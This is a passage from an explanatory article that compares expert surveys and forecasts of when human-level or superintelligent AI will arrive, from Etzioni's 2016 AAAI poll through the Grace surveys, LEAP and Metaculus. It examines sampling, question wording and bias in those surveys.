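The comparison so far has been between forecasts of HLMI and votes on superintelligence. One can roughly correct for this by multiplying, for each year up to 2041, the chance that HLMI arrives in that year by the chance that vastly better machines follow by 2041, and then adding up the results. With the respondents' median answers for the second chance, the total is between 7% and 9%, depending on how one fills in the curve between two and 30 years after HLMI. This estimate is only approximate, because it mixes means with medians and assumes that vastly better machines would follow an early HLMI no faster than a late one.

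The corrected figure is close to the fellows' 7.5%, but only by coincidence, because the 7.5% is not a probability. A proper comparison would need the fellows' average probability, which nobody knows. In the first section's example, the same ticked answers were consistent with average probabilities of 8% and 35%, so the fellows may have agreed closely with the corrected figure or thought an early arrival much more likely.

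The surveys are therefore consistent, but this is weak evidence for either, because Etzioni's results would have been consistent with almost any forecast that put the even-odds date after 2041. They would have conflicted with a survey in which most researchers expected superintelligence by 2030, but Grace and colleagues found nothing like that.

The two surveys may really differ on how likely an early arrival is. None of the 80 fellows chose the next ten years and only six chose the next 25, whereas Alexander picked out several respondents in the Grace survey who were almost certain of HLMI by 2035. This could be because HLMI is a lower bar than superintelligence, or because the Grace survey had a larger share of respondents from Asia. It could also be chance, since only 80 fellows replied.

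A quarter of the fellows said that superintelligence would never arrive, an answer that the Grace survey did not offer. As Zhang and colleagues point out, a gamma curve always reaches 100% eventually, even for someone who thinks HLMI may be impossible. The published medians show only that no more than half of those asked for dates can have ruled HLMI out, because at least half gave 100 years or less for a 90% chance. The true share could have been a quarter, as among the fellows, or close to zero.

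## Did other groups of experts give different dates?

Some did, and the clearest divide is between specialists in artificial general intelligence (AGI) and other AI researchers. AGI researchers, as these surveys use the term, try to build a machine with broad human-level ability directly, instead of working on one task at a time. In most comparisons, they expected human-level machines one or two decades sooner than the others did. Etzioni was therefore right to ask who was in Bostrom's sample, but none of the surveys shows that senior researchers, such as AAAI fellows, expect later dates than junior ones.

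### One questionnaire, four groups

*Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) gives the full results of the questionnaire that Etzioni distrusted. Müller and Bostrom sent it to about 550 people between November 2012 and May 2013, and published a short version of the results in 2014.

The first group had attended a 2011 conference in Thessaloniki on the philosophy and theory of AI. They were mostly theorists, and many doubted claims of easy progress. The second had attended two conferences on AGI in Oxford in December 2012. The third was made up of members of the Greek Association for Artificial Intelligence, which admits only published researchers, and the fourth was the 100 most cited living authors in AI. Müller had organised the Thessaloniki conference, and he and Bostrom had organised or hosted the Oxford ones, so people in the first two groups knew who was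 asking.

Müller and Bostrom's questionnaire defined HLMI less strictly than the Grace survey did, because a machine only had to match a typical human in most professions. They later wished they had said whether "most" meant most kinds of profession or the professions in which most people work.

Respondents chose the years by which they saw a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of HLMI, from 2012 to 5000, or ticked "never".

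| Group | Replies | 10% | 50% | 90% | Chance of superintelligence within 30 years of HLMI | Chance of a bad or extremely bad outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Philosophy and theory of AI | 43 of 88 (49%) | 2023 | 2048 | 2080 | 60% | 35% |
| AGI conferences | 72 of 111 (65%) | 2022 | 2040 | 2065 | 90% | 36% |
| Greek AI association | 26 of about 250 (10%) | 2020 | 2050 | 2093 | 55% | 19% |
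| 100 most cited authors | 29 of 100 (29%) | 2024 | 2050 | 2070 | 50% | 21% |
| All | 170 of 549 (31%) | 2022 | 2040 | 2075 | 75% | 31% |

The dates and the chances of superintelligence are medians. The last column adds the average probabilities for the two bad outcomes, so 31% is not the share of people who expected a bad result.

Bostrom's best-known figure, an even chance of HLMI by 2040, largely reflects the answers of the AGI attendees, who supplied 42% of the replies. Their median date was also 2040, while every other group's was 2048 or later. The unweighted average of the four group medians is 2047.

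The medians also leave out anyone who ticked "never". Seven people (4%) ticked it for a 50% chance of HLMI, and 28 (16.5%) for a 90% chance. A quarter of the AAAI fellows chose "never", but they were answering about superintelligence, which is easier to rule out than a machine that does most jobs as well as a typical person.

### The most cited authors and the AGI specialists

The 100 most cited authors are the closest match in this survey to Etzioni's fellows. Their even-odds date was ten years later than the AGI attendees', but only 29 of them replied, so this gap is uncertain. The two groups' mean dates were almost identical, at 2072 for the most cited authors and 2073 for the AGI attendees. Based on the published spread of the answers, the difference between those means has a standard error of about 27 years, so comparing the means could not have detected a gap of a decade.

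Small surveys of similar people can also differ by ten years. A poll of 21 people at a 2009 AGI conference gave a machine an even chance of passing the Turing test (holding a conversation that people can't tell from a human's) by 2040. A poll of 35 people at a 2011 conference, many of them from the same circle, put human-level machine intelligence at 2050.

The two groups disagreed more sharply about what would follow HLMI. The AGI attendees gave a 90% chance that machines would greatly surpass every human in most professions within 30 years of HLMI, while the most cited authors gave 50%. The average probability of an existential catastrophe was 24% among the AGI attendees and 8% among the most cited authors. Of the AGI attendees, 46% picked whole brain emulation, the copying of a brain in software, as one of the most promising approaches to HLMI, but none of the most cited authors did.

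These answers allow a rough guess at how each group would have filled in Etzioni's form. The most cited authors gave an even chance of HLMI by 2050 and an even chance of superintelligence within another 30 years, which suggests a date of about 2080. The AGI attendees gave 15% for superintelligence within two years of HLMI and 90% within 30, so they would reach even odds about 15 years after 2040, or around 2055. Both dates fall well after March 2041, so the typical member of either group would have ticked "more than 25 years". Etzioni wanted to know whether the field's establishment disagreed with the AGI enthusiasts, but his answer options could hardly distinguish the two groups.

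Hubert Dreyfus, a philosopher and long-standing critic of AI, refused to take part in Müller and Bostrom's survey and called the questionnaire biased and a waste of time. To find out whether people like him would have given later dates, Müller and Bostrom picked 28 non-respondents at random from two of the groups and pressed them to answer. Three did, and the two from the group of most cited authors gave earlier dates than that group's median, but three answers are too few to settle much.

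### Walsh's test

Walsh shared Etzioni's suspicion and tested it by asking for dates instead of offering boxes to tick. In January and February 2017 he surveyed 200 authors from two general AI conferences, using Müller and Bostrom's definition of HLMI. He also surveyed 101 robotics experts and, for comparison, 548 readers of a news article about a program that had beaten professional poker players.

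| Group | 10% | 50% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI experts | 2035 | 2061 | 2109 |
| Robotics experts | 2033 | 2065 | 2118 |
| Readers of the article | 2026 | 2039 | 2060 |

The experts were also more cautious than the readers about jobs. The average AI expert thought machines were likely to threaten 31 of 70 occupations within two decades, while the average reader thought 36 or 37.

The AI experts' date of 2061 is 21 years later than Müller and Bostrom's 2040, and the AGI researchers in Müller and Bostrom's survey can account for only part of that gap. Without them, the three remaining groups had medians between 2048 and 2050, still more than a decade earlier than 2061.

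The answer choices in Walsh's survey may explain some of the remaining difference. He offered only six dates (2025, 2030, 2040, 2050, 2075 and 2100), plus "after 2100" and "never", and estimated the medians by interpolation. A median of 2061 therefore means that the middle answer fell between 2050 and 2075. Anyone who expected HLMI in 2060 had to choose one of those two dates. The 90% dates, 2109 and 2118, are even less precise because they fall after the last date offered.

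The order of the questions may have affected the dates too. Müller and Bostrom's respondents began by choosing promising research methods, whereas Walsh's had to classify all 70 occupations before they reached the question about HLMI. In the Grace survey, people who first considered particular jobs gave much later dates. This can't explain why Walsh's experts and readers differed, though, because the readers also classified the occupations first and gave 2039.

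Those readers were not typical of the public. They had just read about a machine's victory, most readers of the site had a degree, and respondents chose to click through to the survey. Other outsiders have been far more sceptical. AI Impacts' *Group Differences in AI Predictions* compares public statements made since 2000 about when human-level AI would become more likely than not. The median date was 2031 for futurists and 2101 for other people outside AI, but each group had only six people.

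### AGI specialists and other researchers in one survey

Walsh had no separate group of AGI specialists, so he could compare their answers with those of his experts only across two different questionnaires. For *Forecasting Transformative AI* (2019), Gruetzemacher, Paradice and Lee asked both kinds of expert the same questions. In the summer of 2018 they approached randomly chosen attendees at two large conferences, ICML and IJCAI, and at a joint meeting on human-level AI that included the annual AGI conference. They received 164 complete replies, 45 of them from the human-level AI meeting.

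They asked when AI systems would be able to do a given share of the tasks people are paid to do, at least as well as a typical human. The median respondent gave a 50% chance that AI would be able to do 90% of these tasks within 25 years (by 2043) and 99% within 50 years (by 2068).

To see who gave earlier dates, they fitted a regression of the form

log(years until a 50% chance) = constant + job role + region + conference + gender + error

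For a single system able to do 99% of tasks, attendees of the human-level AI meeting expected to wait less than half as long as otherwise similar people from the other two conferences (the coefficient for attending was −0.774, and *e*^(−0.774) is about 0.46). For 90% of tasks, they expected to wait about half as long. They were also surer of their answers, with a narrower gap between the dates they gave for a 10% and a 90% chance.

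This is the best evidence that specialists tend to give earlier dates, because everyone saw the same wording and the regression controlled for job and region. But all the traits in the regression together explained only 6% to 16% of the variation in even-odds dates, so two people with the same job at the same conference could easily be decades apart.

### Optimism or inside knowledge?

AGI specialists may expect early dates because optimists choose to work on AGI. AI Impacts' *Selection bias from optimistic experts* argues that a person's forecast depends on temperament as well as knowledge of AI, and that someone who already thinks human-level machines are close has more reason to spend a career on them. The same argument applies, less strongly, to everyone who goes into AI.

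In the public statements since 2000, the median date was 2033 for AGI researchers and 2051 for other AI researchers. AI Impacts treats that gap of roughly two decades as a likely upper limit on the bias, but says it can't rule out that the gap exists because AGI researchers know more about how their work is going. The sample was small, with 13 statements from AGI researchers and 16 from others in AI.

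Mainstream researchers may be biased in the opposite direction. *Superintelligence Reading Group 2*, a 2014 guide to part of Bostrom's book, cites the AI pioneer Nils Nilsson, who thought that researchers remembered the field's failed predictions and tried to stay respectable by sticking to modest goals. If so, the AGI specialists' dates may be too early and the mainstream researchers' dates too late, and a survey can't show how much each bias contributes to the gap between them.

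People also select themselves when they decide whether to answer a survey. This is a real worry in Müller and Bostrom's survey, where the AGI attendees were the keenest to reply, but less of one in the 2018 survey. By the counts in the paper, 45 of the 120 people approached at the human-level AI meeting finished the questionnaire, a slightly lower share than the 119 of 286 at the other conferences, and the specialists still gave much earlier dates. (The paper also states completion rates for each group that don't match these counts.)

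### How much the definition matters

Gruetzemacher and colleagues asked the same people about several thresholds and found that their answers differed greatly. The median estimate for a 50% chance that AI could do half of all human tasks was ten years, compared with 25 years for 90% of tasks and 50 years for 99%. This suggests that AI able to do "most human professions", Müller and Bostrom's threshold, should arrive decades before AI able to do "every task", the threshold in the Grace survey. That difference alone should make Müller and Bostrom's dates much earlier.

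The effect is hard to find when comparing surveys, however. Grace and colleagues chose a stricter definition than Müller and Bostrom's, and point out that the weaker one should produce earlier dates, other things being equal. But Walsh's AI experts, who were asked about the weaker kind of HLMI, gave it a 50% chance of arriving by 2061, the same year as Grace's respondents gave for the stricter kind.

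Perhaps the machine-learning researchers in the Grace survey were more optimistic than the authors Walsh surveyed, and their optimism happened to cancel out the effect of the stricter wording. Or perhaps people who see only one definition answer about human-level AI in general and pay little attention to the details. The 2018 respondents saw the thresholds in rising order on successive pages, which made the differences hard to miss. None of these surveys gave the two definitions of HLMI to random halves of one group, so they can't separate the effect of the wording from the effect of who answered.

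### Do senior researchers expect later dates?

The evidence so far does not show that more eminent experts give different dates. The Grace survey found no clear effect of seniority or citations, but its estimates were not very precise. Respondents who were one standard deviation more senior predicted a wait about 10% longer, with a 95% interval from 15% shorter to 42% longer. The survey could have missed a moderate effect, especially for people as senior as AAAI fellows, who would be several standard deviations above the average respondent.

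A second survey makes a hidden effect less likely. When Zhang and colleagues ran a similar analysis on answers from 2019, researchers with longer careers gave slightly earlier dates and those with more citations gave slightly later ones, the reverse of 2016. In both years the differences were small enough to be due to chance. Job role, a cruder measure that runs from student to executive, made no clear difference to the even-odds dates in the 2018 survey. In the collection of public statements, the correlation between a person's age and the predicted wait was practically zero (−0.017), according to *Superintelligence Reading Group 2*.

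Müller and Bostrom's survey also suggests that seniority made little difference. The 100 most cited authors, who were older than most academics, gave the same even-odds date as the ordinary members of the Greek association. Their date differed from that of the AGI attendees, but the two groups differed in specialism as well as seniority, and many of the most cited authors were in the United States. Region was the strongest predictor in the Grace survey, so the gap can't be attributed to seniority.

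An older poll suggests that established researchers may have been sceptical. In 2006 Dartmouth College hosted a conference to mark 50 years since the workshop there that launched the field. The organisers asked the audience for the earliest date at which machines could simulate every aspect of human intelligence. Of the 123 people who voted, 50 said more than 50 years and 50 said never. Only nine, or 7%, said within 25 years, almost the same share as among the fellows Etzioni surveyed ten years later. The audience included every surviving participant in the 1956 workshop, but it also included graduate students, and the published totals don't show who voted for what.

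Walsh came close to testing directly whether senior researchers give different dates from junior ones. His robotics group included fellows of the engineering society IEEE, whose standing is comparable to that of AAAI fellows, but he combined their answers with those of ordinary conference authors. Etzioni's poll can't answer the question either, because it included no junior researchers.

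## How have surveys of AI researchers moved since 2016?

Surveys of AI researchers in 2016, 2019 and 2022 all put an even chance of human-level machines at about 2060. In October 2023, little more than a year after the 2022 survey, researchers answering the same question put the date at 2047, 13 years sooner. That is still later than March 2041, when the "more than 25 years" option began on the form that AAAI sent its fellows. The 2023 answers are now more than three years old.

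### 2019: an easier target, the same date

Baobao Zhang, who had worked on the 2016 survey with Grace, led the first repeat in the autumn of 2019. Zhang and colleagues wrote to all 2,652 authors from the 2018 meetings of NeurIPS and ICML, and 524 replied (20%). A technical error left some questions out of some copies of the survey, so the team sent a corrected version the following March. In the end, 289 people gave a usable forecast of human-level machines.

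On average, respondents gave a 50% chance that by 2060 machines would be able to do more than 90% of economically relevant tasks better than the median person paid to do them. By the same method, the 2016 answers gave 2058, but for machines that could do every task. An easier target should have an earlier date, as it did in the 2018 survey by Gruetzemacher and colleagues. The nearly unchanged date could therefore hide a shift towards later dates, unless respondents paid little attention to the definition.

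Zhang's team also repeated the original question to the 352 people who had answered it in 2016. This was apparently the first time anyone had asked the same people for an AI forecast twice. Eighty-four replied, and the team could match 49 of them to their earlier answers. As a group, those 49 had given HLMI an even chance of arriving by 2062, but a little over three years later they moved that date to 2076.

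That change was not statistically significant, and 49 people are too few to show that the field had become more sceptical. They were also slightly unrepresentative, since only 14% had taken their first degree in Asia, compared with 29% of those who did not reply the second time. Researchers educated in Asia tend to give earlier dates. Still, neither group's answers suggest that researchers were bringing their dates forward in 2019.

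The 2019 respondents did expect some nearer milestones sooner than the 2016 respondents had. They gave AI an even chance of writing a *New York Times* bestseller by 2034, compared with 2059 in the 2016 survey when its answers were reanalyzed in the same way. Zhang and colleagues suggest advances in language models may explain the change. If so, the respondents took the new models as evidence about writing but not about human-level machines in general.

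### 2022 and 2023: thirteen years in fourteen months

Grace repeated the survey between June and August 2022, a few months before OpenAI launched ChatGPT. She again invited authors from NeurIPS and ICML, and 738 of them (17%) took part. On average, they forecast a 10% chance of HLMI by 2029 and a 50% chance by 2060. The 50% date was one year earlier than in the 2016 survey. The wait had therefore shortened from 45 years to about 37, roughly the amount of time that had passed between the surveys.

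The next survey ran from 5 to 24 October 2023 and was much larger. The team added a journal and three conferences, including AAAI's own. They wrote to about 20,000 people, and 2,778 replied (15%). The average forecast was now a 10% chance of HLMI by 2027 and a 50% chance by 2047.

The new venues do not explain the change, because the 58% of respondents who had published at NeurIPS or ICML, the two original conferences, held much the same views as everyone else. Sampling error is also an unlikely explanation for the difference from 2022 (*p* = 0.0001 among respondents who were asked to give years).

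The answers before curve fitting, which Adamczewski lists for 2023, show the change since 2016 more directly. Among respondents asked for a year, the median time until an even chance of HLMI fell from 40 years in 2016 to 20 years in 2023. Among those asked for probabilities, the median chance of HLMI rose from 10% to 30% within 20 years, and from 30% to 50% within 40 years.

The forecast date for the full automation of labour also moved, first later and then earlier. It was 2138 in the original report of the 2016 survey (the 2025 paper gives 2136), 2164 in the 2022 survey and 2116 in the 2023 survey. The forecast dates for automating all tasks and all occupations ought to be the same, but they were still about 70 years apart.

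Between 2022 and 2023, the forecast wait for HLMI fell from about 37 years to 24, and the wait for full automation fell from 142 years to 93. Both shrank by about a third, as one would expect if respondents had become generally more optimistic about the speed of AI and had shortened every long wait in proportion, without working out how the two milestones relate.

The forecasts for particular tasks changed far less. The two surveys had 32 tasks in common, such as folding laundry or finding a security flaw in software. On average, the even-odds date moved only one year earlier, and for 11 tasks it moved later. Researchers expected most of the tasks within about ten years anyway, so there was less room for a large change.

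The surveys cannot show what caused the shift, because nobody asked respondents what had changed their views. Between the surveys, ChatGPT was released, two open letters about AI safety were widely publicised, and governments first took a serious interest in regulating advanced AI. Researchers could have been responding to the technology, their colleagues' opinions or the general mood.

### The 2041 line

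The table puts each survey's even-odds date beside March 2041.

| Survey | What machines must be able to do | Even-odds year | Position relative to 2041 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 survey | every task (HLMI) | 2061 | 20 years after |
| 2019, new sample | over 90% of economically relevant tasks | 2060 | 19 years after |
| 2019, people asked again | every task (HLMI) | 2076 | 35 years after |
| 2022 survey | every task (HLMI) | 2060 | 19 years after |
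| 2023 survey | every task (HLMI) | 2047 | 6 years after |
| 2023, only those asked for years | every task (HLMI) | 2040 | 1 year before |
| 2023, only those asked for probabilities | every task (HLMI) | 2057 | 16 years after |
| 2016 survey | every occupation | 2138 | 97 years after |
| 2022 survey | every occupation | 2164 | 123 years after |
| 2023 survey | every occupation | 2116 | 75 years after |

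The headline figure from the 2023 survey was 2047, slightly later than the 2041 cutoff for "more than 25 years" in the 2016 question. Interpolating between the published points (20% by 2031 and 50% by 2047) puts the average respondent's estimate at about a 40% chance of HLMI by 2041. The figure from the 2016 survey was just under 30%.

One row falls on the other side of 2041. Respondents asked for years gave an average date for a 50% chance that was 17 years away, while those asked for probabilities gave one 34 years away, so the wording alone could put the reported view of AI researchers on either side of 2041.

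The result also depends on whether the 25-year cutoff is counted from 2016 or from the date of the later survey. If these researchers had received the fellows' form in October 2023, with the question changed to ask about HLMI, the option "in the next 10–25 years" would have run until October 2048. A researcher who expected HLMI in 2047 would have ticked it. A newspaper could have reported such answers as a change of mind across the profession, even though 2047 is still after the original cutoff of 2041.

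The fellows were predicting superintelligence, however, and forecasts of that changed less. In 2023 the median respondent gave a 10% chance that machines vastly better than humans at all professions would exist within two years of HLMI, the same as in 2016. The median for 30 years after HLMI rose from 50% to 60%. Multiplying these chances by the chance of HLMI in each year, as in the rough calculation for 2016, gives about a 10% chance of vastly better machines by 2041, compared with 7% to 9% from the 2016 answers. Researchers expected faster progress in 2023, but 2041 was then only 18 years away, rather than 25.

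Grace's team also estimated a date by asking respondents how much of the distance to human-level performance their own area of AI had covered since they started working in it, then projecting the same pace forward. If an area had covered a third of the distance in ten years, it would need another 20. The median projection was 19 years, or 2042. HLMI could take longer, because each projection covers only one area and HLMI requires even the slowest area to reach human level. But the method ignores any acceleration, and 60% of respondents said that progress had been faster in the second half of their time in the field.

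Adamczewski thinks the survey should have a single headline forecast that combines the answers about tasks and occupations. His version gives a 20% chance of full automation by 2048, 50% by 2073 and 80% by 2103. He is only moderately confident that combining the answers is an improvement, and averaging two contradictory answers doesn't resolve the contradiction. His figures on the spread of opinion are more useful, showing that a quarter of the experts gave less than a 1% chance of automation by 2048 and another quarter gave more than 60%.

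### Checking for bias

Only 15% of the researchers invited responded, so the results could be badly skewed if the other 85% hold different views. As in 2016, Grace's team offered payment ($50 in 2023) and kept the invitation vague, describing the topic only as "the future of AI progress". They wrote individually to every author they could reach, sent repeated reminders and did not let the survey spread by word of mouth. They also tested the questions by having people explain aloud what they thought each one meant.

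They then looked for signs that these precautions had failed:

- **Dropouts.** Of those who began the 2023 survey, 95% finished it, and on average 96% of the people who saw a standard question answered it.
- **Prior interest.** Only 7.6% had thought extensively about when smarter-than-human machines would arrive, and 10.3% about their effects on society. People with a strong interest in the subject were therefore a small minority.
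- **Known differences.** The team looked up details of people who had not replied. Women were about two-thirds as likely as the average person to take part, and people with a first degree from Asia were 84% as likely.

The low response rate among researchers educated in Asia matters most for the dates. They expected HLMI earlier, so the 2047 date would probably have been a little earlier if they had replied at the normal rate. Women tended to expect less extreme outcomes, good or bad, but they made up only about a tenth of the people invited.

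The dropout rate was much higher in 2022, when 27% of those who started the survey did not finish. Respondents were also gloomier that year, with 48% giving at least a 10% chance to an outcome as bad as human extinction, compared with 38% in 2023. The difference could be because unconcerned people were more likely to quit the 2022 survey partway through, or because opinions changed.

### The critics, and Grace's replies

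Most public criticism of the survey has been about its questions on human extinction, and little about its forecast dates. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* objected to how the survey framed those questions. It also brought up the influence of effective altruism, a movement that aims to do as much good as possible with limited resources and increasingly treats AI as an existential threat to humanity. Open Philanthropy and the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which both fund work on AI risk, paid for the survey.

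Grace replied to this and other complaints in October 2025, in AI Impacts' *FAQ*. On framing, she points out that half the respondents answered questions about everyday risks, such as misinformation and inequality, before the survey mentioned extinction. On funding, she says that money for this kind of work was easy to find, so there was little reason to please anyone. She adds that much of the money went to paying respondents, and that it would be odd to spend $100,000 on reducing bias while trying to introduce it.

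As in 2016, the survey showed each person only a random selection of questions, and some critics wrongly concluded that most respondents had skipped questions. Nearly everyone answered some version of the extinction question.

A harder objection is that people worried about AI were more eager to take part. Grace agrees that they probably were, but argues that there were too few of them to affect the results much. Her best evidence is that respondents who had thought "a little" or "very little" about the social effects of smarter-than-human machines gave a median 5% chance of extinction or something similar, the same as the whole sample. This is a good test of the 5% figure, but she does not report the same test for the 2047 date, which bears on Etzioni's question.

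Others have questioned whether respondents who answer 5% really believe the chance is 5%. In a study by Karger and colleagues, members of the public gave extinction probabilities almost a million times lower after seeing examples of rare events, such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of being killed by lightning. Grace answers that someone whose real estimate was 0.0001% would naturally type 0 or 1, not 5. She also notes that respondents who had thought hard about the subject gave similar or slightly higher numbers. This makes carelessness a less likely explanation, but it doesn't show that the numbers are accurate.

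On the response rate, she cites an analysis of 199 surveys in which the median was 26%, but the expected rate for surveys sent to more than 20,000 people was only about 10%. The survey's 15% is respectable by that standard, though well below the 41% that Etzioni got from a much smaller and more eminent group.

Grace concedes that the experts' forecasts vary with the wording of the question and differ so much from one another that most must be quite inaccurate. This is the most serious weakness for anyone who wants a date. She recommends treating the results as rough estimates. She thinks they are mainly valuable for disproving the common claim, close to Etzioni's headline, that nobody who works in AI is worried about it.

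### Earlier dates, but the same estimate of danger

Between 2022 and 2023, researchers' forecast date for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) moved 13 years earlier, but their median estimate of the chance of an extremely bad outcome stayed at 5%, and the mean fell from 14% to 9%. These estimates should have risen if Etzioni was right that experts worry less when they think superintelligence is far away.

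Researchers have become less hopeful and more interested in safety since 2016, and most of that change came by 2022, while the expected date hardly moved. Between 2016 and 2022, the median chance they gave to an "extremely good" outcome fell from 20% to 10%, and the share who wanted society to give more priority to AI safety research rose from 49% to 68%. That share rose only to 70% in 2023.

The share of respondents who considered the problem Stuart Russell warns about among the most important in the field also rose, from 5% in 2016 to 13% in 2023. Another 41% called it very important in 2023. Most still did not think it more valuable to work on now than other problems in AI.

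Some of the 2023 answers were consistent with Etzioni's view. Of those asked, 55% said that people's concerns about future risks from AI were due largely or almost entirely to misunderstandings of AI research.

A University College London survey in the summer of 2024 was larger still, with 4,260 respondents, though only about 4% of those invited took part, according to AI Impacts. The reported questions were about attitudes rather than dates. Tech Brew (2025) reports that 54% of respondents thought AI had more benefits than risks, 33% thought the two were about equal, and 9% thought the risks were greater.

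The London team also asked, "What worries you most about AI?" Their Responsible AI UK article, *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, answers its title question with "Our survey suggests not". An open question like this shows what people worry about most, but not whether they rule out extinction, because someone can give it a 5% chance and still worry more about something likelier. Grace's respondents seem to have thought this way. When they rated 11 possible harms, the spread of false information came first, with 86% calling it a substantial or extreme concern.

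### AAAI asks its members about method

AAAI returned to the subject in March 2025 with a report on the future of AI research, led by its outgoing president, Francesca Rossi, but it did not repeat Etzioni's question. According to AIhub's *AAAI 2025 presidential panel on the future of AI research* (2025), the report covers 17 topics, including AGI, a loose label for broadly human-level AI.

To include the views of the whole association, the panel ran a survey that drew 475 responses. According to AAAI (2025), 67% of the respondents worked mainly in academia and 19% in corporate research, and about a fifth were students. TechSpot and others highlighted the finding that 76% thought it "unlikely" or "very unlikely" that scaling up current approaches would produce AGI.

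The 2025 survey is the closest thing to a second poll of the AAAI after Etzioni's, but it does not confirm his result, because it asked about method rather than timing. In 2016, more than nine-tenths of respondents put superintelligence more than 25 years away or ruled it out. In 2025, about three-quarters of a different AAAI group doubted that the leading method would produce AGI. Someone who thought AGI was impossible would have answered "unlikely", but so would someone who thought it needed one new idea that would be found within five years.

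Another difference is that Etzioni polled only fellows, while the 2025 respondents came from the association at large. AAAI's description does not separate the fellows from the other respondents.

According to van der Weij's forum post about the report, 77% of respondents to the panel's survey gave priority to designing AI systems with an acceptable balance of risks and benefits, and 23% to pursuing AGI directly. That result fits Etzioni's wish that researchers would attend to nearer problems. It also fits the wish of Russell, a contributor to the report, that they would make machines safe before making them more powerful.

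### How old the 2023 reading is

Grace's team collected the 2023 answers 38 months ago. They posted the results in January 2024, and the *Journal of Artificial Intelligence Research* published the paper in October 2025, so the figure of 2047 can look newer than it is. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review of the field from April 2026, still gives it as the result of the most recent large expert survey. The review also says the date for full automation is much later because full automation requires economic deployment, but Grace's team had told respondents, "Think feasibility, not adoption."

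AI Impacts ran the survey for a fourth time in 2024, and Grace wrote on its blog in October 2025 that the results were "coming soon". In May 2026, that post was still the newest on the blog.

The 2023 survey's age matters because researchers' forecasts had changed so quickly just before it. Their even-odds date moved by one year over six years, then by 13 years in the 14 months before October 2023. Anyone relying on the 2022 survey in late 2023 would have been badly out of date, and the 2023 survey is now much older than the 2022 survey was then.

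Staff at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, gave much more optimistic answers. *The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026) compared the staff's expectations with those of American adults. Among staff, 91% expected AI to be able to make a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, compared with 39% of the public. More than half of the staff also expected AI to be able to do at least 80% of their current work by then, compared with 5% of American workers.

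These figures can't be added to the table, because a Nobel-level discovery is a lower bar than doing every task. People who join a company that builds advanced AI are also likely to be optimistic about it, like the AGI conference-goers in Müller and Bostrom's survey, though the staff may know more about what the newest systems can do. Until someone publishes a new survey of conference authors at large, there is no way to tell how far, if at all, they have moved towards the staff's view since 2023.

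## How far have forecasts shortened in the 2020s?

Forecasts have shortened a great deal, but the amount varies widely by forecaster and milestone. In November 2026 the AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group, predicted that AI would probably be able to replace human AI researchers during 2027. Six months earlier, a panel of experts had put AGI at about 2050, even though its definition of AGI excluded physical work. Forecasts have also lengthened at times. The AI Futures Project moved its dates later in late 2025, then earlier in each of three updates during 2026.

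### A panel that answers every month

The Forecasting Research Institute runs the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), a monthly survey of AI scientists, people in industry, policy researchers and economists. It also surveys members of the public and *superforecasters*, people with a measured record of unusually accurate forecasts on many kinds of question. LEAP surveys the same people repeatedly, so a change in their answers is easier to interpret than a change between two samples of conference authors.

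LEAP's eighth survey ran from 20 April to 11 May 2026 and asked about AGI. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* gives the definition, a commercially available AI system that meets two conditions:

- In every mainly non-physical occupation, it outperforms a professional at the 90th percentile (by 2025 standards) on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks.
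- Running it costs no more than five times as much as the equivalent human labour.

The median expert gave an 80% chance that most LEAP panellists would agree before 2100 that such a system existed. If they did, the median expert expected it in 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. The superforecasters also gave 80%, and their median year was 2047.

The 2050 date leaves aside the 20% chance that AGI does not arrive this century, so the experts' date for a 50% chance of AGI is later. Multiplying the two sets of answers gives a 20% chance by 2039, 40% by 2050 and 60% by 2065. By this estimate, the experts gave AGI a 50% chance of arriving by the late 2050s, and a little under 25% by March 2041, the end of the last dated option on the AAAI fellows' form. The estimate is rough because medians don't strictly multiply.

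The conference authors surveyed in 2023 gave an earlier date, 2047, for a harder target that included physical work. The panel may be more sceptical because it includes economists and policy researchers, or because its question is settled only when a majority of panellists agree.

The institute gives no earlier answer to the AGI question, so there is no way to tell how far the panel's date has moved. It did repeat a question about AI's impact that it had asked in the summer of 2025. The question uses a scale on which level 7 is a "technology of the decade", such as credit cards, level 8 is one of the century, such as electricity, and level 9 is one of the millennium, such as agriculture. Over nine months, the average level that experts expected AI to reach by 2040 rose slightly, from 7.86 to 8.06. The superforecasters' average rose about twice as much, from 7.50 to 7.89, which is still a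 small change.

### The scenario question that the institute had to correct

One of LEAP's first questions, from 2025, included descriptions of slow, moderate and rapid progress in AI. Respondents estimated what percentage of panellists would, at the end of 2030, choose each scenario as the best match for what had happened. The institute at first reported these estimates as if they were the probabilities of the three scenarios.

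Those are different quantities. Suppose a panellist is certain that progress will fall halfway between slow and moderate, and that the panel will split evenly over which label fits. The panellist should then answer 50% for each, despite having no doubt about what will happen. Commenters on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP* raised the problem, and the institute revised both the post and the underlying report.

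Critics also disliked the scenarios because even the slowest one described systems not far short of AGI by the end of 2030. A panellist who expected much less had no suitable answer.

The 2026 AGI question also depends on what panellists will agree about, but it avoids the first mistake because forecasters give the probability that a majority will agree.

### Metaculus

Forecasts shortened most in the 2020s on Metaculus, a public website that combines forecasts from anyone who enters one. In the four years to early 2025, the average forecast there fell from about 50 years until AGI to about five, according to *Shrinking AGI timelines*, a review of forecasts by the career advice charity 80,000 Hours.

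Metaculus's definition requires a single system to pass a set of tests, including a long conversation with judges trying to identify it as a machine, exam and programming questions, and the assembly of a model car. A machine could pass them all and still be unable to do most jobs, so this is a much lower bar than HLMI. People also choose whether to forecast on the site, and those interested in AI are probably overrepresented.

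80,000 Hours looked at five kinds of forecaster and found that every group had shortened its estimates. It thought none of the groups was especially reliable and concluded that the forecasts neither establish nor rule out AGI before 2030.

### AI 2027, and the retreat from it

*AI 2027*, published by Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues on 3 April 2025, is the best-known short-timeline forecast of the decade. Daniel Kokotajlo had worked at OpenAI, and Scott Alexander had reviewed the Grace survey. Their detailed scenario has AI taking over all coding early in 2027 and reaching superintelligence by the end of that year.

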